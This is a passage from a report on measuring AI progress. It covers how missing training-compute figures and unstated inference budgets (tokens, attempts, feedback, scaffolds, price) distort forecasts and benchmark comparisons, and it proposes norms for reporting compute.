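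Sensitivity analysis starts from a best guess and measures how much it matters. Suppose the analyst assumes that closed models continued to grow fivefold a year, then multiplies both unpublished figures by a factor k. The estimated growth for all eight models becomes

growth = 3.9 × k^0.2

Estimated growth is 2.4-fold if both guesses are ten times too high and 6.1-fold if both are ten times too low. The estimate falls to threefold if the hidden models used about 28% of the assumed compute.

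Multiple imputation replaces each missing value with several random draws from a range of plausible values. The analyst repeats the calculation for each set of draws and reports how much the results vary. Epoch AI's confidence grades could supply the ranges. If both unpublished figures in the example had the grade "Likely" (a factor of 10 either way) and their errors were independent, their uncertainty alone would put growth between 2.7-fold and 5.6-fold. If one mistaken assumption pushed both estimates in the same direction, the range would widen to between 2.4-fold and 6.1-fold.

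Multiple imputation does not solve the problem of non-random gaps. Standard software assumes that data are missing at random, and the imputed values for closed 2026 models would have to be based on older or open-weight ones. Hughes and colleagues warn that dropping incomplete cases is sometimes better.

Epoch AI took a simpler approach when it compared compute growth in China and elsewhere using data from January 2025. It filled in a single benchmark-based estimate for each of 11 important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and dropped the other models without figures. It found that compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in China since late 2021 and 4.8-fold elsewhere. Adding the 11 estimates made no noticeable difference to these rates, which is a useful but limited sensitivity check. Following only the largest model at each time, instead of the ten largest, had more effect, changing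 the rates to 3.1-fold in China and 4.2-fold elsewhere.

Under the top-ten rule, a large model without a compute figure can't qualify, so a smaller model takes its place and the frontier appears lower than it was.

### Forecasts by release date

Forecasters can avoid the missing compute figures by plotting capability against release date, which is public for nearly every model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, without using dates or compute. On that scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Costa accepts that a forecast by release date may be useful when compute is missing.

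Forecasters can extrapolate progress over time without waiting for disclosure. If whatever drove past progress continues at the same pace, they don't need to know what it was. But this method doesn't explain why progress happens, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their simple extrapolation leaves out the drivers of the trend. Epoch AI has used a similar scale to detect faster progress from 2024. The scale shows when progress sped up but not why, and Epoch AI can only point out that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

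The missing explanation matters most if compute growth slows. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) started from METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In their model, this time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which improves as developers use more compute for experiments. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon.

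OpenAI projects that its compute spending will slow from about 2028. Under that projection, a horizon of one month at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay would be seven years. A forecast based on date alone would not include these delays.

The result depends on contestable assumptions. In the model, experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms, so AI researchers can't speed up progress without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues also had to work around gaps in the compute data. They estimated OpenAI's compute from its spending, guessing which chips it used and at what price. They then checked the relationship between compute and time horizon within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The fit was good, but that doesn't establish that the relationship holds for the closed models in the forecast.

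### Two forecasts of how many models will cross a threshold

Epoch AI's May 2025 forecast of how many notable models will exceed compute thresholds covers only models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate. Epoch AI is open about this gap and compares the number of these models with the number of all notable base models.

| | 2023, counted | 2025, extrapolated | 2030, extrapolated | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
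| All notable base models | 70 | 88 | 155 | 12% |
| Those with a compute figure | 44 | 61 | 140 | 18% |
| Share with a figure | 63% | 69% | 90% | |

Epoch AI concludes that including all models would make little difference, because the two extrapolations for 2030 differ much less than its optimistic and pessimistic scenarios do. But the extrapolations are close only because they have the share of models with a compute figure rising to 90%, and Epoch AI itself says frontier developers have been publishing less. If both growth rates continued, models with a figure would outnumber all models by about 2032, which is impossible. The main scenario already has 162 models with a figure in 2030, more than the extrapolated total of 155.

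Comparing totals also doesn't show which models are missing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) used the same database and found four models above 10^25 FLOP in 2023. Another 26 base models from that year lack compute figures, so without further assumptions the true count could be anywhere from 4 to 30. It was surely near the low end, since few companies had enough chips, but even four more models above the threshold would have doubled the count.

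The number of models with compute figures has fallen slightly since 2021, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to incomplete data. In its optimistic scenario, Epoch assumes the whole decline is a reporting lag and continues the earlier growth of 25% a year. This is a sensible sensitivity analysis, but it suits late reporting better than secrecy. A late model enters the database once its paper gathers enough citations, but a figure that a developer keeps secret may never appear.

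Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their fit because of the lag. They forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and say that this 90% interval doesn't account for the database's selection of notable models. As a possible correction, they tried giving smaller models a larger share of total compute. This addresses small models missing from the database, but not large closed models whose developers withhold the figures. They set the largest 2024 model at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, inferred from benchmark scores.

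Both forecasts did reasonably well when tested on past years. Epoch AI's two-year predictions were off by five models on average, and Kumar and Manning's intervals contained every historical count. However, the counts used to make and check the predictions came from the same database, so a model without a compute figure was missing from both sets.

Epoch AI set out to predict only the models that would appear in its data with a compute estimate, but a regulator needs the number of models that actually cross the threshold. Epoch AI's main scenario has about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Without compute figures for the newest closed models, nobody will be able to count how many there are.

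## How unstated inference budgets distort model comparisons

Forecasters who plot benchmark scores against release dates avoid the gaps in training figures, but the scores depend on inference compute that testers often don't report. A model scores higher if it can work for longer, make more attempts or learn whether its last answer was right. If a newer model had more of these advantages than an older one, part of the apparent progress comes from how the models were tested.

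Published descriptions of model tests often omit the inference budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) checked 61 descriptions of tests on seven benchmarks, including launch posts, model cards and leaderboards. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, 47 no time limit and 34 no number of independent runs per task. When a limit is missing, readers can't tell whether the tester set none or didn't report it.

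Budgets also change between tests by the same organisation. McFadyen and colleagues list a limit of 100,000 tokens for Epoch AI's July 2025 test of Grok 4 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The limit was 1 million tokens when Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro that November. Epoch AI stated both limits, but a reader who sees only the two scores will credit the newer model with the effect of the larger budget.

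### The parts of an inference budget

An inference budget has at least seven parts, and testers can change any of them without changing the model.

| Part | What the tester decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | How much text the model can process before the test stops | 16,000 or 10 million |
| Reasoning setting | How long the model reasons before it answers or acts | Low, medium, high or maximum effort |
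| Number of attempts | How many answers the model can submit in one run | One, or as many as it likes |
| Feedback between attempts | What the model learns about its last answer | Nothing, right or wrong, or a partial score |
| Parallel runs | How many times the model starts the task afresh | One, five or 1,024 |
| Scaffold | Which tools, memory and instructions the model has | A command line, or a summary of earlier work |
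| Time limit | How long a run can last | 10 minutes to 3.3 hours |

The parts of an inference budget interact. A time limit restricts how many tokens a slow model can generate, so faster chips can raise its score. A budget of millions of tokens is of little use without a scaffold that condenses earlier work, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

Even the number of tokens depends on the counting rule. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, usually processes the whole conversation again at each step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the final conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but counting the whole conversation at every step gives 1,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100), or about 5 million tokens. Most of these are cached, meaning the provider has stored the earlier calculations and can reuse them.

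In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) include cached tokens in their budgets. They argue that this choice only shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic scale, because the amount of text in each step has a maximum. That is reasonable within a study that uses one counting rule, but two testers with different rules could report token counts fifty times apart for the same run.

### Inference-scaling curves and an invented example

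An inference-scaling curve plots a model's score against the inference compute the tester allowed. McFadyen and colleagues build one from long runs. For each run i, they record its best score, s_i, and the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score, κ_i. The average score at a budget of t tokens is then

S(t) = (1/n) × Σ s_i × 1(κ_i ≤ t)

where n is the number of runs and 1(κ_i ≤ t) equals 1 if the model reached its best score within t tokens and 0 if it didn't. One set of long runs therefore provides the whole curve. In a July note on measures of ability, METR (2026) warns that reading a long run at an early point is not always equivalent to doing a short run, because a model that knows its budget may plan differently.

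Suppose model A scores 50% with 100,000 tokens per task and gains 5 points with every tenfold increase in the budget. Model B scores 35% at that starting budget but gains 15 points with every tenfold increase.

| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50% | 35% | A by 15 points |
| 1 million | 55% | 50% | A by 5 points |
| 10 million | 60% | 65% | B by 5 points |
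| 100 million | 65% | 80% | B by 15 points |

The curves cross when 50 + 5x = 35 + 15x, where x is the number of tenfold increases. This gives x = 1.5, which is a budget of about 3.2 million tokens. A tester will rank A first below that budget and B first above it.

Using different budgets for the two models can even reverse their ranking. If A's developer uses 100 million tokens and B's uses 1 million, the published scores are 65% and 50%. A appears to lead by 15 points, but B would lead by 15 if it also had 100 million tokens.

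The ranking also depends on the target score if that is fixed instead of the budget. Model A needs a tenth as many tokens as model B to reach 50%, but more than twice as many to reach 60%.

The straight lines in the example are a simplification, but some real curves look similar. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points on the institute's cybersecurity tests.

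Model rankings can change with the number of tokens allowed. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) compares four open-weight models at seven output limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B led with 62% at 256 tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored 49%. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS led with 95%, and Llama 3.3 70B had fallen out of the top two. On GPQA Diamond, the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, led at 512 tokens, and Llama 3.3 70B led at 1,024. GPT-OSS came first at 4,096, but its lead of 51% to 50% on 198 questions is too small to count as a reversal.

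Many of these models lost points because they ran out of tokens before giving an answer. Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B, which reasons at length, hit the limit on 60% of the GPQA questions even at 4,096 tokens. On another mathematics test, GPT-OSS led overall at that limit, but Qwen led on the problems that all four models finished. Some of the reversals depend on which model finishes in time, not on which one reasons better. That distinction matters more to a researcher than to a customer with a strict limit.

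Two models' score curves do not always cross as the inference budget grows. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research group concerned with AI risk, reports that models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. A developer that used a tenth of the training compute needed about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for it. This is compatible with the crossings in the token-limit study, because that study's four models differ in training method as well as size. Curves are probably most likely to cross when one model has learned to reason at length and the other to answer briefly.

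### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

The most thorough study of the problem so far is the one by McFadyen and colleagues, who work at the AI Security Institute (AISI). They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The five benchmarks in the main experiment were

- TerminalBench, which consists of tasks on a computer's command line
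- SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of changes to real software
- FrontierMath
- HealthBench, from which they took the hard medical questions
- Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields

Every model had the same scaffold, a high reasoning setting, and a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. The scaffold replaced earlier work with a summary when the conversation grew too long. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended early if another model judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent.

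Each model made five runs per task under each of two feedback conditions. In one, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned.

McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity evaluations, again with five runs per task. One has 71 short hacking challenges, with a limit of 50 million tokens. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens. With these data, the study covers 12 models.

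The table shows the average gain from a typical published budget to the largest budget in the main experiment, and the spread across models.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
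| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The spreads for the first two benchmarks are almost as large as the gains, so some models benefited much more than others. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means solving about 1.4 more problems.

More tokens improve results on the two software benchmarks, but the measured gains are small because the most generous published budgets already capture most of the benefit. The benchmarks' leaderboards limit time or turns, not tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues estimated the equivalent token budgets from their own runs. For SWE-Bench Pro, the estimates ranged from 473,000 to 16 million tokens, and the team measured the gain from the top of that range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarizes this and related work, started from 1 million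 tokens instead and reports an improvement of about 25% on the two benchmarks when the budget rose to 10 million.

On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and budgets hundreds of times larger added almost nothing. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On the hacking challenges, where a model can see whether an attack worked, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. About 8% of the cyber tasks in AISI's earlier work were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

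### Repeated answers and parallel runs

Allowing more than one answer improved results on all five main benchmarks. The gain from the first submission to the best was largest on Humanity's Last Exam (17.3 points), followed by SWE-Bench Pro (14.4), HealthBench (14.2), TerminalBench (10.4) and FrontierMath (6.4). Nearly doubling the token budget had added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro. A report that included the exact token limit but not the number of submissions would omit the part of the budget that affected scores most.

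Feedback had the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam, where further answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9.3 when it wasn't. Feedback helped less on SWE-Bench Pro (16.0 points compared with 12.7) and had no clear effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

These gains are larger than many users would get. McFadyen and colleagues gave each run credit for its best answer, even when neither the model nor a user could have known which answer that was. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then made it worse. Best-answer scoring is realistic for a programmer who can check each answer with reliable automatic tests, but not for a patient who can't tell which of several pieces of medical advice is best.

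A tester can also divide the same number of tokens among several independent runs. Going from one long run to ten shorter ones raised the share of tasks solved from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but added only about 3 percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. These figures count a task as solved if any of the ten runs succeeded, so the user again needs a way to recognise the right answer. Newer models generally gained less, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

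Liu and colleagues found that the best way to divide a token budget can lie between one long session and many short ones. They gave an agent 100 million tokens for a problem that involved packing shapes tightly. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players, and beat ten short sessions by 355. Those margins correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of direct comparisons. A published budget of "100 million tokens" would not distinguish between the three arrangements.

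### Whether fixed budgets understate newer models

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that tests with a fixed budget can increasingly understate what new models can do. This conclusion holds only if newer models gain more from additional tokens than older models do. Higher scores at large budgets are not enough to show this, since newer models may also score higher at small budgets.

On three of the six benchmarks in this analysis (the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench), newer models improved faster once they had begun to solve tasks. The rank correlations between release date and rate of improvement were 0.6 to 0.94 on these three, weak on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Each correlation comes from only six to ten models. The conclusion that newer models improve faster is fairly well supported for long technical tasks, but not for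 benchmarks in general.

A small token budget can also exaggerate or hide progress, depending on how newer models improve. If they solve the same tasks with fewer tokens, a small budget exaggerates progress, because they can finish tasks on which older models ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found such savings on four of the six benchmarks, but found more consistently that newer models solved tasks that older ones could not, and that these tasks were often harder. A small budget hides this progress if the harder tasks need more tokens.

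The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the tokens agents needed with the time skilled people needed on 289 software and cyber tasks, and found that the two rose roughly in proportion. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

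Unstated inference budgets also affect forecasts based on time horizons. On AISI's cyber tasks, the best models' time horizon at an 80% success rate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the estimated doubling time was more than a third shorter. Two forecasters could use the same models and tasks but disagree about the speed of progress because they set different token limits.

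Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that people also work longer on bigger tasks. If a model's cost stays at the same fraction of the human cost as tasks grow, its higher token use reflects the size of the task rather than a new dependence on inference compute. But this is also a reason to let the budget grow with the task, as an employer would.

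### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

OpenAI's o3 is the best-known early case of a model with two inference budgets and a score for each. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested a preview version on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that most people find easy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results for 100 non-public puzzles.

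| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle, as now listed | $26 | $4,560 |

Dividing the total tokens by the number of puzzles, and then by the samples per puzzle, gives about 56,000 tokens per sample at both budgets. The larger budget therefore gave o3 more attempts at each puzzle without making each attempt longer. Compute rose about 172-fold but time only elevenfold, so OpenAI must have run many samples in parallel. The additional compute raised the score by 11.8 points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase.

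ARC Prize published both scores and made efficiency a required part of its results. The costs were less stable than the scores. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original price of the smaller-budget run on 400 public puzzles as $6,677, or about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, which raised the cost of the same run to $66,772. Its estimate for the larger budget rose from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per puzzle, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*.

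ARC Prize later adopted o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which cut the cost of the larger budget to $4,560 per puzzle. It seems to have missed the run on public puzzles, which the page still lists at $66,772, although the run's 111 million tokens would cost $8,880 at that price.

The price also affected whether the result qualified for the leaderboard, which had a $10,000 limit. The smaller run on the non-public puzzles costs $2,680 at the current rate but would have cost about $20,000 at o1-pro's rate.

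OpenAI never released the model that achieved these scores, and it confirmed in April 2025 that the released o3 was a different version. The Decoder reported that the released version scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. The budget can't explain the whole difference, since OpenAI had trained the preview model on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles and has not said how much that helped.

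Recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page, updated to 20 November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 also scores 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar interactive environments. The cost of a given score has also fallen. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting for $0.67 per puzzle. That is slightly higher than o3's score with its larger budget, at about 1/7,000 of the cost now listed for that o3 result.

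The effort setting still makes a difference on harder tests. Going from low to high effort raised Opus 4.8's score by 4 points on ARC-AGI-1 but by 10 on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now plots scores against cost and connects a model's results at different reasoning levels with a line, forming a short inference-scaling curve.

The scaffold also affects the cost. GPT-6 Astra's standard run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,098, while a run with OpenAI's context-management software cost $18,817, according to R&D World. In the cheaper run, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. A model can therefore take few actions and still use thousands of dollars of compute to choose them.

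### What outsiders can see of a closed model's budget

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can count every token and calculate the FLOP, but outsiders depend largely on the bill to estimate how much compute a closed model used. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) explains that the major providers show customers at most a summary of a model's reasoning but charge for all of it. In tests of OpenAI's models, *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) found that the hidden reasoning was often more than ten times as long as the visible answer. Customers can see how many reasoning tokens the provider says it used, but they can't check that number against the full reasoning text.

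A token count also doesn't show how the provider used the tokens. A total of 100,000 could be one long chain of reasoning or ten shorter ones from which the provider chose an answer. If the provider runs attempts that it neither bills nor reports, the total will be too low. ARC Prize knew how many samples o3 produced because OpenAI had specified the number, but it could only speculate about how o3 worked. Token counts are even harder to interpret for services in which several agents cooperate, because the agents also use tokens to coordinate.

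FLOP are even harder to determine without the number of active parameters. A provider can also change how it serves a model without changing the model's name. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming agent, from high to medium because long delays made the program seem frozen. Someone who tested Claude Code before and after that date would have compared two budgets. The model's weights had not changed, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) notes, and the lower default did not affect customers who used the model directly through the API.

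Restricted access can solve part of the problem. When Anthropic supplied its Mythos Preview model to AISI, AISI could set its own limits on tokens and runs. But AISI received two versions under that name, and only the newer one completed both of AISI's simulated networks, so even a tester with special access needs to record which version it used.

### Default settings as a standard

All this may matter little to ordinary customers, who use the default settings. For them, a score at those settings is the most useful one. METR adds that a single score is enough when the curve is nearly flat, as on HealthBench.

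But the default is also a budget, and the Claude Code case shows that it can change overnight and differ between two products that use the same model. Many customers also choose another setting for important tasks. A score labelled "default" is useful only if the report also gives the product, the date and the resources the model used.

Default settings are a particularly poor standard for assessing danger, because someone who wants to break into a computer network can pay for more attempts. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. In its own cyber tests, a run with the larger limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a test at the default setting would miss an ability that costs little to obtain.

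### Tokens, FLOP and price as rival units

Comparing models at a matched budget requires choosing a unit for the budget, and that choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose model A from the invented example has 100 billion active parameters and costs $2 per million tokens. Model B has 20 billion but costs $10 per million tokens, perhaps because its developer takes a larger profit. If A scores 55% using 1 million tokens, the matching budget for B depends on the unit.

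| Unit held equal | B's tokens | B's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (1 million) | 1 million | 50% | A |
| Price ($2) | 200,000 | 40% | A |
| FLOP (2 × 10^17) | 5 million | 60% | B |

Different models divide text into tokens differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) shows that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes between four and nine tokens, depending on the tokenizer, and warns against using token counts as a stable measure of length. But the variation is modest for most benchmarks. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) found that one tokenizer used at most 1.22 times as many tokens as another for the same English text, and that the ratio was similar or smaller for programming languages but more than 5 for Tamil and Khmer. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports a twofold difference between two models' token counts for the same prompts.

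At model B's rate of improvement, a 22% difference in tokens changes the score by about 1.3 points and a twofold difference by about 4.5. A fivefold difference would change it by more than 10, so tokens are a bad unit for comparing models on a test in Tamil. In English, the tokenizer usually matters much less than a tenfold or hundredfold difference in budget.

A more serious objection is that larger models use more compute per token. When Llama 3 8B beat Llama 3.3 70B with 512 tokens each, the larger model used almost nine times as many FLOP per token. FLOP are the better unit for studying how efficiently models turn compute into correct answers, but they are still an incomplete measure of the resources used. *Token-as-a-Utility* calculates that, for one model on one chip, the hardware cost of an output token is 22.5 times higher when the chip serves a single request than when it serves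 70 together. The FLOP per token are nearly the same in both cases, but a chip with only one request spends most of its time waiting for data.

Price is the strongest candidate for a common unit. It is public even for closed models, it covers whatever the provider bills, and METR points out that it can be compared with the cost of human labour. *Switchcraft* calculates the actual cost of each query from the tokens a model used, which avoids the common mistake of comparing models by price per token. A model with a low price per token may need many more tokens.

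Price doesn't measure compute, because it includes profit and can change when the model hasn't. ARC Prize's cost estimates for the same completed o3 runs varied tenfold. A developer could move ahead of a rival on a chart of score against cost just by offering a discount.

Combining a system's score and cost into one number requires a judgement about how much accuracy is worth. *The Cost of Knowing* (2026) compares a cheaper agent with a system that generates four answers and picks the best. The four-answer system scored higher on factual accuracy, 0.917 to 0.910, but used nearly four times as many tokens. After a deduction for cost, it scored lower, 0.517 to 0.522. A hospital and a maker of quiz games might reasonably choose different deductions and rank the two systems differently.

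Price on a stated date is the best unit for a buyer, and FLOP is the best for a researcher who can obtain it. Token counts are the most useful to publish because readers can convert them to a price at any later date and, for open-weight models, to FLOP. They are especially useful if the tester lists input, output and cached tokens separately. Several organisations have proposed fuller rules, which the section "What a benchmark report should state about compute" describes.

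## What a benchmark report should state about compute

A benchmark report should at least state the inference compute budget. Under more demanding proposals, testers would report how many tokens the model actually used and how much the run cost, compare models at matched budgets, or report the whole inference-scaling curve.

| Norm | Distortion it removes | Distortion it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| State the budget | Readers credit a model with the effect of a larger allowance | Models use different shares of the same allowance |
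| State tokens and cost used | A high score hides a high bill | Models are still at different points on their curves |
| Compare at matched budgets | Extra compute passes for extra ability | The ranking may hold only at the chosen budget |
| Publish the curve | One tester's choice of budget decides the ranking | Tools, feedback and marking still affect every point |

Costa writes a benchmark score, Y, in a form that helps to explain the table. Slightly simplified, it is

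Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

where h stands for one version of a benchmark, θ for the model's ability, p for the protocol (such as prompts and scaffold), r for the inference budget, j for the judge that marks the answers, and ε for random error. Someone who doesn't know r can't tell whether a higher Y comes from a higher θ. Matched budgets hold r constant and a curve shows Y at many values of r, but p and j can still differ between testers.

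### Stating the budget

Unstated settings make it hard to explain why two testers get different scores. Epoch AI ran a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points, compared with a published claim of 65%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but can't identify them, because benchmark administrators often don't report which prompt they used or how much randomness they allowed. It publishes the settings for its own runs and, for most benchmarks, logs with token counts.

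An effort level's name is a poor substitute for a token limit. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) asked several OpenAI models to draw a pelican on a bicycle and recorded the cost at each effort level. The token counts below assume that the entire cost was for output tokens.

| Effort level | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18.37 cents (3,700 tokens) | 11.55 cents (2,900 tokens) |
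| Extra high | 33.85 cents (6,800 tokens) | 17.70 cents (4,400 tokens) |
| Maximum | 63.21 cents (12,600 tokens) | 88.71 cents (22,200 tokens) |

The newer model used about a third fewer tokens than the older one at extra high effort but three quarters more at maximum effort. These ratios are rough because they compare single drawings, but a chart that compared the two models "at maximum effort" could easily be comparing different budgets.

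### Stating tokens and cost

Even an exact limit doesn't show how much of it a model used. Artificial Analysis therefore publishes the cost per task beside each model's score on its combined index. The figures for the two GPT-6.2 models come from Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026), and the others come from Artificial Analysis's pages, including *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

| Model at its highest setting | Score | Cost per task |
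|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | $4.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | $1.01 |

Fable 5.2 leads by three points but costs more than six times as much per task as GPT-6.2 Astra. Sol matches GPT-6 Astra at about a sixth of the cost. Artificial Analysis also lists time per task, which was 44.1 minutes for Fable 5.2 and 19.2 minutes for GPT-6 Astra.

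Output tokens alone would be a misleading measure of this work. Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million tokens during the test but processed 28.3 billion tokens of input. At the list price of $8 per million tokens, that input would cost about $226,000 without caching, or about $4,500 if all of it qualified for the 98% cache discount.

Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness, is another example. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into the network in every run they completed. The success rate alone doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

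GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of its runs before they succeeded. The median cost works out to about $2.30 per million tokens, while OpenAI charges $8 for uncached input, so most of the tokens were probably cached.

Individual runs can also vary widely around the median. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The costs also don't apply to a different setup, because a misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the network and start from a better position than AISI had intended.

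### Matching the budgets

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, used matched budgets when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (CAISI, 2026). It ran every model in the same simple scaffold on tasks that required tools. It allowed 1 million "weighted tokens" on a hacking benchmark and on PortBench, in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs, it allowed 500,000. CAISI defines weighted tokens in an appendix to an earlier report, so readers can't easily convert the limits into ordinary tokens or dollars from this evaluation alone.

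DeepSeek's results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The choice of benchmarks probably explains most of the disagreement, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond and found the largest gaps on tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. On the hacking benchmark, V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, though CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the tasks. Both models had the same token limit, so the limit can't explain the gap.

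The eight-month lag applies only to CAISI's budgets. AISI found that models kept improving on its hacking challenges as the token limit rose to 50 million, and a larger limit might widen or narrow the gap between V4 Pro and its rivals. CAISI also notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and token budget.

CAISI also compared V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, which it chose as the closest American equivalent. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI included only tasks that both models solved, so that a model wouldn't look cheap because it stops early on hard problems. But customers also pay for failed attempts, which this method leaves out.

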